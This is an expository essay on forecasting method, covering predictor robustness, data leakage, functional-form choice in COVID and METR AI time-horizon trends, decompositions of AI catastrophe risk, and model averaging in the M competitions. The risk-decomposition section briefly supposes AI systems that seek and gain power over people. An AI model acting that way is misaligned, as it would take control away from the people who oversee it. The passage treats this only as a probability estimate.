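Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have only about a hundred countries to compare and dozens of plausible predictors, many of which overlap. A predictor that is significant in one regression may no longer be significant when one more variable is added.

Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, tested how much the results of growth regressions depend on the choice of predictors. They kept a few standard predictors, such as initial income and schooling, and added other variables in every combination of up to three. A predictor counted as robust only if it stayed significant and kept the same sign in every regression. Almost no predictors met this standard, and the main exception was the share of national income that a country invests.

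The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin argued in 1997 that this test was too strict, because a single unfavourable regression could rule out a predictor. He looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead and found that a substantial number of variables were strongly related to growth. The standard for keeping a predictor is therefore also a specification choice, as is the treatment of unusual countries. Sturm and de Haan's *Determinants of Long-term Growth* (2005) used a method that limits the influence of outliers, and the list of significant predictors changed again.

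Forecasts can be stable even when the list of chosen predictors changes. Corruption and inefficient bureaucracy may both measure bad government, so a regression can switch from one to the other and predict much the same growth. These studies were about which variables are related to growth, and they provide less evidence about how well anyone could forecast it.

Economists have proposed many predictors, such as dividends relative to share prices, for the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested them all in the same way. For each year, they fitted a regression to earlier data only, forecast the next premium, and compared the error with that from simply forecasting the average premium up to that point.

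In the annual data, 15 of 17 individual predictors had larger errors than the baseline average. A "kitchen sink" regression, which used all but one of the predictors, had an R² of 0.14 on the data used to fit it. Its typical error out of sample was about six percentage points larger than the baseline's. Choosing whichever combination had worked best so far also did worse than the baseline. Several predictors owed much of their apparent success to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

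Campbell and Thompson (2005), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, replied that predictors that were significant in the original data generally did beat the historical average once forecasters imposed sensible restrictions. One restriction, according to *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, is that the forecast premium can never be negative, because investors would not hold risky shares if they expected to earn less than the interest rate. Such restrictions use judgement to rule out a model's implausible forecasts. Even with them, most of the predictors that economists have proposed since have not beaten the historical average.

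*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) examined 29 newer variables from 26 papers, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), lists 54 results for old and new variables over different horizons, of which 38 have a negative out-of-sample R².

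UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest* reports that the team doing the retest could reproduce the findings of all but two of the 26 original papers from the original data, so mistakes in those papers are not the main reason the predictors later stopped working. It suggests that markets became more varied, that researchers had tried many predictors and published those that happened to fit, and that investors may have traded on the published ones until they stopped working. The last explanation applies only where people can change the outcome by acting on a forecast, which they can't do with the path of a storm.

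### Leakage

One of Welch and Goyal's predictors compares consumption with wealth and income, using a formula whose coefficients have to be estimated from data. When they estimated the coefficients from the whole period up to 2005, the predictor looked excellent, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.17. But this meant that the formula used for a forecast in 1970 was based partly on data from the following 35 years. When they used only the data available at each date, the R² was −0.04.

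This is an example of leakage, in which a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe three main forms:

- The test data influence the model. This happens if a researcher chooses predictors using all the data and only then sets some aside for testing.
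- A predictor gives away the outcome. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the researcher makes claims about. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Testing a forecasting model on years before those used to train it also belongs here.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 the count on their project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures do not show how common leakage is overall, because the researchers were looking for reviews that had found errors. The share of affected papers in these reviews ranges from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging.

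Kapoor and Narayanan also investigated the prediction of civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They found 12 papers that tested their forecasts on separate data and that shared all their code and data. Leakage had caused errors in four of the 12, the same four that had reported a large advantage for complex models.

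In the first of these papers, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information could pass from one to the other. This had a large effect because 95% of the test data was missing. Two later papers reused the filled-in data. The fourth included predictors that came close to measuring civil war itself, and its models were almost perfectly accurate.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and none of the corrected models beat a forecast that each country would stay as it had been the year before. Leakage had improved the scores of simple models too, but complex models gained more from it because they are better at picking up accidental patterns. A comparison of methods can therefore favour the more complex one only because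 the data contain a leak.

### Checking someone else's predictors

Most of these problems are hard to see from a model's accuracy alone, but a reader can find many of them by asking about its inputs.

- Find out when each number became available. Welch and Goyal waited a month before using inflation figures in their monthly forecasts, because the government publishes them a month late.
- Look for predictors that are consequences of the outcome or other names for it. Be especially suspicious if a model is almost perfect at a task that other people find hard.
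- Ask how many predictors the modeller tried, and whether the test data played any part in the choice. If they did, ask for a test on newer data.
- Divide the number of cases by the number of predictors. If the result is below about 15 or 20, ask how equal weights would have done. For rare events, count the events as well. One civil-war model had an AUC of 0.85, but the test data contained only 11 outbreaks, and the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.
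- Ask for a comparison with a simple baseline, such as last year's outcome or the historical average.
- Remove a predictor, or replace it with a similar one, and see how much the forecast moves. A change in the coefficients matters less if the forecast stays the same.
- Check whether the accuracy comes from a few unusual years, as it did with the oil shock.
- If the forecast starts from a base rate, ask for the number of cases behind it, and for the rates in the next wider and next narrower class.

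## Choosing the functional form

After choosing predictors, a modeller must still choose the functional form. In most of the tasks Dawes studied, the new cases resembled the old ones, and simple sums of the predictors did well. The form matters far more when a forecast goes beyond the range of the data, as any projection of a trend does.

Suppose a quantity was 100 at step 0, 110 at step 1 and 121 at step 2. A straight line, growth of 10% per step and an S-curve that levels off at 200 all describe it well:

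line = 99.8 + 10.5*t*

growth = 100 × 1.1ᵗ

S-curve = 200 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−0.2*t*))

| Step | Observed | Line | 10% growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110.3 | 110 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 121 | 120.8 | 121 | 119.7 |
| 3 | | 131 | 133 | 129 |
| 10 | | 205 | 259 | 176 |
| 20 | | 310 | 673 | 196 |

All three functional forms fit every past value to within about 1%. Their forecasts are only about 4 apart at step 3, but at step 20 the highest is more than three times the lowest.

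The growth curve and the parabola 100 + 9.5*t* + 0.5*t*² both pass through all three points, so the growth curve's perfect fit is no reason to prefer it to the parabola, which gives 490 at step 20. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any series exactly. If the measurements could be off by 1%, the S-curve's small miss is no evidence against it. Comparing fit can rule out forms that match the data badly, but it is not enough to choose among the rest.

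Forecasters also can't determine the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part. An S-curve with a ceiling of 400 fits the three points to within about 0.1% and gives 329 at step 20, while one with a ceiling of 1,000 gives 486.

### What can settle the choice

Knowing the mechanism helps most. A debt at 10% interest grows exponentially, because the interest is a share of the debt. If a builder has one crew that finishes about ten houses a year, the total number of houses grows linearly. If the series counts the households with broadband in a village of 200, growth has to slow down, and only the S-curve makes sense at step 20. Knowing a limit like this helps even someone who knows little about how broadband spreads.

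A modeller with a longer series can also test the forms, but she has to test them as far ahead as she plans to forecast. Holding back a few random points from the middle of the series only shows how well each form fills gaps. For a forecast 20 steps ahead, she should fit each form to, say, the first 30 steps, compare its forecast for step 50 with what happened, and repeat this from other starting points. The test assumes that the process will not change. If she still cannot decide, she might use a damped trend, which lets growth fade gradually and has a good record in forecasting competitions.

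### Early forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Most early COVID-19 forecasts came from models of transmission, which estimate how people move from susceptible to exposed, to infected, and then to recovered or dead. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, these models generally implied that most people would become infected unless governments took countermeasures, and they projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe. Most could not predict when deaths would peak and decline, or allow for changes in people's behaviour. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington therefore fitted a curve directly to the number of deaths instead, in a model it released on 26 March 2020.

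*Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, which used a similar method, gives the basic curve:

deaths up to day *t* = (*p* ÷ 2) × [1 + erf(*α*(*t* − *β*))].

Here *p* is the final number of deaths, *β* is the day of the peak, and *α* sets how fast the epidemic rises and falls. The function erf is a standard S-curve that runs from −1 to 1, so total deaths follow an S-curve and deaths per day follow the bell curve of the normal distribution. IHME combined 13 copies of the curve, shifted in time, which made the final shape somewhat more flexible.

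A bell curve is symmetrical, so it implies that if 30,000 people have died by the peak, another 30,000 will die afterwards. It also implies that the daily growth rate falls by the same amount every day. If daily deaths are rising by about 20% a day and that rate drops by one percentage point a day, they will peak after 20 days and be falling by about 20% a day after 40 days. Social distancing was a good reason to expect a peak, but not to expect the decline to mirror the rise, since people might reduce their contacts only enough to stop the growth.

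In early April IHME's model forecast about 60,000 US deaths by early August. Deaths passed that number before the end of April and exceeded 150,000 by early August. Daily deaths peaked in April but fell much more slowly than they had risen. In early May IHME added a model of transmission, and its forecast for early August nearly doubled, from about 72,000 to about 134,000. States were also easing their restrictions by then, so the new form probably accounts for only part of the increase.

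The transmission models described the mechanism better, but their projections of millions of deaths were not good forecasts, because they assumed no countermeasures and people and governments did respond. Forecasting deaths also required forecasting behaviour, for which nobody had a reliable formula.

### METR's trend in AI task length

In AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI model about eight times on every one. For each model they then fitted

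chance of success = σ[*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)],

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. The value *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can work.

The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to nearly two hours for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted exponential growth and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They did not try more flexible curves, because with only 12 leading models these would probably have fitted noise. The problem with an S-curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is that its early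 part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can imply wildly different ceilings.

In March 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. Over the next 20 months, doubling every seven months would raise that to about 7 hours, and doubling every four months would raise it to 32. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, which is equivalent to doubling about every 4.2 months.

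Both doubling times appear in METR's work. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, fitted exponential growth to three periods, using both METR's original tasks and a revised set. The last column extends the trend on the revised tasks for 20 months, starting from one hour.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | One hour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 9 hours |
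| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 117 hours |

Every row uses the same form, so the results range from 9 to 117 hours only because the starting year differs. Starting in 2023 comes closest to what happened. But the January figures include models released after March 2025, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast that month. Kwa and colleagues already had a hint of faster growth. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days, which would have given about 19 hours. They had little confidence in the recent trend because only seven leading models had come out in 2024 and early 2025.

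They had also tested the long-run trend by estimating it from models released since 2023 and extending it backwards. The result agreed with the older data to within the margin of error. This was a reasonable test, but shortly afterwards the trend turned out to be too slow.

#### Whether the acceleration will last

The release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a plausible cause of a change around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures at about the time companies began releasing them. Companies train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, and it is easy to check whether a program works. That is a reason to give recent data more weight for software tasks, though perhaps not for tasks whose results are harder to check.

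The same mechanism could also be a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. By November 2026 the slowdown had not come. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which still means roughly tenfold growth a year.

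Some forecasters adjusted the trend by judgement. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. In November METR estimated a horizon of 27 hours, so her original adjustment looks about right, although the new tasks make this a loose comparison.

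#### How solid the measurements are

The change of tasks matters because a horizon depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Long tasks are especially hard to time. METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 durations are estimates. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours on the revised set are unreliable.

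The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is also too long by that factor, and the growth rate stays the same. The reanalysis could not test whether METR introduced a bias by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

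For distant forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. Kwa and colleagues calculated how long it would take to go from one model's horizon of 39 minutes to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. At their long-run growth rate, this takes about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8.

The trend may also be weak evidence about work outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, it would mainly delay the forecasts by about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly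 between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, but if the difference persists, the 27-hour forecast would be a poor guide to most real work even though it was good for the benchmark.

### Faster-than-exponential growth in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Part of the support for its dates came from a model that extended METR's trend until AI could outperform the best human programmers. The forecasters allowed for different forms of growth. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

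This small change has a large effect. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds 10*D*, however large *n* is. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Growing from one hour to about 1,000 hours takes ten doublings, or 26 months, compared with 40 months under ordinary exponential growth. Reaching a million hours takes only nine more months, compared with another 40. The starting horizon also hardly matters, because a model that starts at four seconds reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at an hour.

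One argument for this form is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone ever builds such an AI, the long-run trend must at some stage have been faster than exponential. AI that speeds up AI research could also make the trend faster than exponential. But neither argument shows when the curve should begin to bend, or whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last or only 2% less.

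In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued mainly that the model's superexponential curve was weakly justified and fit METR's earlier data poorly. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo agreed to correct several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty, but they did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion. They also defended publishing an imperfect model because it let others see and criticize their reasoning. Lifland had released an updated version while titotal was writing, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it.

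*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a curve has to match past data. titotal's demand for a close match seems right for a curve that is meant to describe a trend already under way. If the forecasters believed growth would speed up only later, a poor match would matter less, but the data would not support the curve either.

The first results fell below the superexponential curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% reliability, up from 20 minutes for earlier models. Another commenter pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of that year. The best model METR measured in late 2025 had a horizon of about five hours at 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% are usually four to six times shorter, so the line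 was several times too high.

The forecasters have since built a new model that represents how automation speeds up research, but events in 2026 went faster than it predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and infer that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

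This time they compared several forms. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Fitting an exponential to staff's own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that matched the factor of 1.7, gave February 2027. These dates span only about 16 months, partly because the forecasts do not extend far beyond the data.

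However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and it was guessing when it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The restricted version of the full model also keeps only futures to which the full model gave a very low probability. That is sensible if the model was right and an unlikely future happened, but not if its functional form was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed and reached no firm conclusion.

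Further ahead, the forecast still depends on the functional form. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, 20 more months of doubling every four months would give 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If doublings slowed to one every seven months, the result would be about 196 hours, a little over a month of work. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the result would be about 2,600 hours, more than a year of work.

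### Products and sums of probabilities

Breaking a question into parts also means choosing a functional form, because the forecaster decides which parts to multiply and which to add. Hickman's two estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI show how much this can matter. One followed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six conditions must hold in turn:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.161, or 16.1%.

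The factors are the chances that powerful AI is feasible, that people want to build it, that safe versions are harder to build than dangerous ones, that some of the dangerous ones seek power over people, that some of them succeed, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Her other estimate used a breakdown by Jonathan Mann, a fellow member of her forecasting group. It asks whether AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause doom, and whether one team of AIs will have all three:

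0.304 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.017, or 1.7%.

Most of the gap comes from the 10% she gave for means, which she would have had to raise to 93% for the two answers to agree. Yet in Carlsmith's version she had given an 80% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would be feasible, and a 55% chance that AIs trying to take power would succeed. The questions are not identical, but each breakdown led her to think about AI's capabilities differently. Comparing them shows which belief she needs to examine.

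#### What goes wrong in long products

When a forecast multiplies probabilities, each one should assume that all the earlier conditions hold. Hickman wrote out these conditions for Carlsmith's factors but not for Mann's. If she estimated motive, means and opportunity separately, her product is probably too low, because an AI with the means to cause a catastrophe is also more likely to find the opportunity. For example, two events that each have a 50% chance happen together 25% of the time if they are unrelated, but 50% of the time if they always go together.

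Errors in the same direction also multiply. If six factors are each 10% too low, their product is 53% of what it should be. The number of steps can change the answer even when the event is the same. A cautious forecaster who assigns 90% to every likely step will reach 59% with five steps and 35% with ten.

A product of this kind also describes only one route to the outcome. Lifland objected that Carlsmith's version makes safety look easy, since blocking any step is enough to prevent the catastrophe. A forecaster could instead list the things that must go right to avoid catastrophe. If there were six, each with a 90% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 47%.

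Carlsmith also checked his product of probabilities in another way. He had originally put the overall risk at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. When he considered that figure directly, he found it too low and revised his estimate upwards. The check exposed a conflict between his model and his judgement that was not visible in the final 5%, though it does not show which number was right.

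#### What goes wrong in long sums

Long sums tend to err in the opposite direction, by making an event seem too likely. Hickman added up the ways Xi Jinping could leave office, including dying, retiring, being deposed and taking a different title, and forecast a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd's forecast was 94%.

If 33 independent risks each have a 1% probability, the chance that none occurs is only 72%, since 0.99³³ is about 0.72. If each risk were 0.1%, that chance would be about 97%. Few people can intuitively tell 1% from 0.1%, especially for something that has never happened, and a vivid story may make even 1% seem too low. Adding another risk to the list can only raise the estimated chance that at least one occurs.

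Hickman notes that she treated the risks as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed. This mistake does not explain why her total risk was too high. The chances of mutually exclusive events add up, so 33 such risks of 1% would total 33%, more than the 28% she gets by treating them as independent. Overlap between the risks would make the total too high if, for example, she had counted illness and retirement separately when illness was the most likely reason to retire.

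A base rate for the whole event would have been a better check. If leaders in that position last ten years on average, the chance that one leaves in a given four months is about 3%. She could then have asked whether anything on her list justified a risk nine times as high.

#### Trying several and then using judgement

Hickman advises forecasters to try several breakdowns, average them with more weight on those that make most sense, and then follow their intuition. If a sophisticated model gives 10% and that feels too high, she says to trust the feeling. This is good advice for a question like the one about Xi, because the outcome is known within months and an experienced forecaster has had feedback on many similar questions.

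It is harder to defend for a catastrophe by 2070. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody has had the chance to develop a skilled intuition about such events, and practice at forecasting short-term politics may not carry over. Averaging the estimates requires yet another choice, because the plain average of 16.1% and 1.7% is 8.9%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 5.2%. The forecaster's breakdowns may also share mistaken beliefs, which averaging would not correct.

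A forecaster may also keep trying breakdowns until one matches what she already thought. The calculation then adds only an appearance of rigour. She can guard against this by writing down her intuitive estimate first and publishing every breakdown she tried.

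## Picking one model or averaging several

A forecaster who has tried several functional forms has several forecasts and must turn them into one. She can pick the model that looks best or average the forecasts. Large retailers face this choice for thousands of products at a time, so they usually leave it to software.

The models on offer are mostly simple. The most widely used family in business is exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and moves it part of the way towards each new figure:

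new level = *α* × latest sales + (1 − *α*) × old level.

With *α* = 0.3, an old level of £20,000 and latest sales of £22,000, the new level is £20,600, which is also the forecast for every future month. Other members of the family add a trend, a seasonal pattern or both. A second family, ARIMA, forecasts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors.

A damped trend is a compromise between a flat forecast and a straight line:

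forecast *h* months ahead = level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ) × slope.

If the level is £20,000 and sales are rising by £200 a month, an undamped trend gives a forecast of £22,400 in a year's time. With *φ* = 0.9 the forecast is about £21,300, and it never exceeds £21,800 at any horizon. Setting *φ* to 1 gives the straight line, and setting it to 0 gives the flat forecast. Since *φ* can also take any value in between, estimating it from the data is a way of choosing between models by degrees.

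### Picking by fit

Since fit alone favours models with more adjustable numbers, an information criterion adds a penalty for complexity. For models with normally distributed errors, Akaike's information criterion is, apart from a constant,

AIC = *n* × ln(average squared error) + 2*k*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of quantities the computer had to estimate. The software fits every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest AIC.

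A monthly seasonal pattern adds about 12 quantities to estimate. With 60 months of data, including the pattern improves AIC only if it lowers the average squared error by more than 33%. For short series, statisticians recommend a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2*k*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1) to the penalty, where *k* is the number of estimated quantities and *n* the number of observations. With 24 months of data, going from 3 quantities to 15 improves AICc only if it lowers the average squared error by about 97%, which hardly any real seasonal pattern could do.

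Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, show how picking one model can go wrong. They generated artificial series, so they knew the right model for each. One set came from an exponential smoothing process with a strong seasonal pattern. Given 24 months of data, automatic exponential smoothing did not choose a seasonal model for any of the 200 series. Its error was 2.7 times that of repeating the value from the same month a year earlier. The right model was among the candidates, but there was too little data to justify choosing it.

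Having to choose a model's form increases errors even for series without a seasonal pattern. On three kinds of such series with 24 observations, an ARIMA program that chose its own form made errors 10% to 14% larger than one that was given the true form and only had to estimate its parameters.

Another weakness is that AIC usually measures how well a model predicts one step ahead. The best model for forecasting one month ahead may be a poor choice for forecasting next year, because real models are approximations and only an exactly true model would have the same best settings at both horizons. *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) applied four exponential smoothing models to 1,428 monthly series and found that AIC picked the most accurate one in 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice.

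### Picking by a test on later data

The alternative is to hold back the later part of the series and keep whichever model forecasts it best. As when testing functional forms, the forecaster should test the models at the horizon she cares about and from several starting dates. Unlike AIC, this method can compare forecasts from any source, including a person. The main drawback is that she needs enough data to set some aside, which a shop with a new product doesn't have.

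She also has to choose a measure of error, which can determine which forecast ranks best. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a product that sells nothing in about 70% of periods. Forecasting zero for every period was best by average absolute error but among the worst by squared error, and a shop that followed that forecast would never stock the product.

The model that scores best on holdout data can forecast worse than expected, even with plentiful data. The M5 contest asked teams to forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart, and for three months they could check their entries against an earlier 28-day period. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports that 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, and that 12.2% would have if every team had chosen its best entry. The organisers attributed the gap to misleading scores from the earlier period, but part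 of it is hindsight, since a team with twenty entries will usually have one that did well by luck.

The M5 winner tested his models on four separate 28-day periods and looked at both their average error and how much their errors varied. One type of model was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more. He averaged the forecasts from both types instead of picking one.

### What the M competitions showed

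M5 belongs to a series of contests started by the forecaster Spyros Makridakis. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods forecast at least as well as sophisticated ones. Leading statisticians did not believe them, so Makridakis invited experts to try for themselves. The first competition, in 1982, tested 15 methods and nine variations of them on 1,001 series. The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* reports that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate, that averages of several methods beat the individual methods on average, and that the rankings depended on the error measure and the horizon. The economist Paul Newbold objected that a single contest could not settle such a complex question, but the next two gave similar results.

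The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series and appeared in 2000. A simple method called Theta did best. It is equivalent to exponential smoothing plus half of the series' long-run trend, so it assumes that growth will partly fade, as a damped trend does. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that Theta's average percentage error was about one percentage point below ARIMA's. Damped trends also did better in M3 than flat forecasts or undamped trends.

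Complex methods took the lead in M4, which had 100,000 series. The benchmark was an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, with no trend, a straight trend and a damped trend. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, which had an error 9.4% lower than the benchmark's. But complexity alone did not help. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that all six pure machine-learning entries lost to the benchmark, and that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were averages, mostly of statistical models. A simple median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the two leading entries.

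Machine learning clearly won the M5 competition in 2020. The winner, a student in South Korea, had an error 22.4% below that of exponential smoothing. This time the 42,840 series all came from one retailer and covered the same dates, so one model could learn from thousands of products at once. Teams could also use prices, holidays and promotions as predictors. Averaging remained important, and each of the top three entries was an equally weighted average of several models. The winner built 220 models and averaged six for each series.

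The top 50 entries beat exponential smoothing by 40% on average when forecasting Walmart's total sales. For individual products, the advantage was only about 3%, because whether a particular shop sells two or three units of something on a given day is largely chance.

### One model for every series

Time-series foundation models might make much of this selection unnecessary. They are large neural networks, trained on a huge collection of series, that can forecast a new series without further fitting. They come out ahead in several benchmarks from 2026. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three such models each beat every statistical and neural baseline in the comparison on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which uses newly arriving data from ten sources, they also generally beat statistical methods, though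 no single model was best at both point and probabilistic forecasts.

Choosing among models matters less than you would think from their rankings. The model introduced in *t₀* (2026) came 11th of 17 on GIFT-Eval, but its score was only 5.8% short of second place.

Older benchmarks may overstate these models' accuracy, because the test series may have been in their training data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count of 401 datasets used to test 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data. The team therefore generated 7,200 series of its own, covering nine kinds of process and four lengths.

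Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, was the safest choice in that test for forecasts up to 12 steps ahead. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in all 36 combinations of process and length, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. But the classical methods did worst on series with only two years of monthly data, and without those series, ARIMA's error was at most 1.62 times the best. On one type of seasonal series with four or more years of data, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Four other foundation models had worst cases about as bad as ARIMA's or worse.

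TimesFM-3 has no clear advantage on real data with long histories. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, it was level with the entries that came fifth to seventh in 2018. Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the end of the documented training data. ARIMA's average scaled error was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607, a difference that could be due to chance. The foundation models' advantage was clearest with short histories. When each method saw only the last 24 months of the M4 series, TimesFM-3 scored 1.046, compared with 1.096 for an average of classical methods and 1.175 for ARIMA.

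They can also fail in odd ways at long horizons. On simulated series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. A person looking at the graph would probably have rejected that forecast.

### Selecting by eye

Most forecasting software lets users override its choice of model. To find out how well people choose, Petropoulos and colleagues recruited 693 participants, mainly students but including 90 practitioners. Each participant worked through 32 monthly series from M3, choosing among four exponential smoothing models that differed in whether they included a damped trend and whether they included seasonality. About half the participants looked at the four forecasts on a graph and picked one. The others said whether each series had a trend and whether it was seasonal, and the program selected the model that matched their answers.

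The researchers chose the series so that AIC picked the best model in half of them. Its usual rate is 36%, so this choice favours the algorithm. The table gives two measures of error over the following 12 months. The scaled error is each method's error divided by the average month-to-month change in the past data.

| Method | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | 1.104 |
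| AIC | 24.6% | 0.971 |
| Person picks a forecast | 23.5% | 1.031 |
| Person answers the two questions | 23.3% | 0.982 |
| Equal average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.985 |
| Average of AIC's choice and the person's | 22.9% | 0.930 |
| Average weighted by five people's choices | 21.7% | 0.903 |

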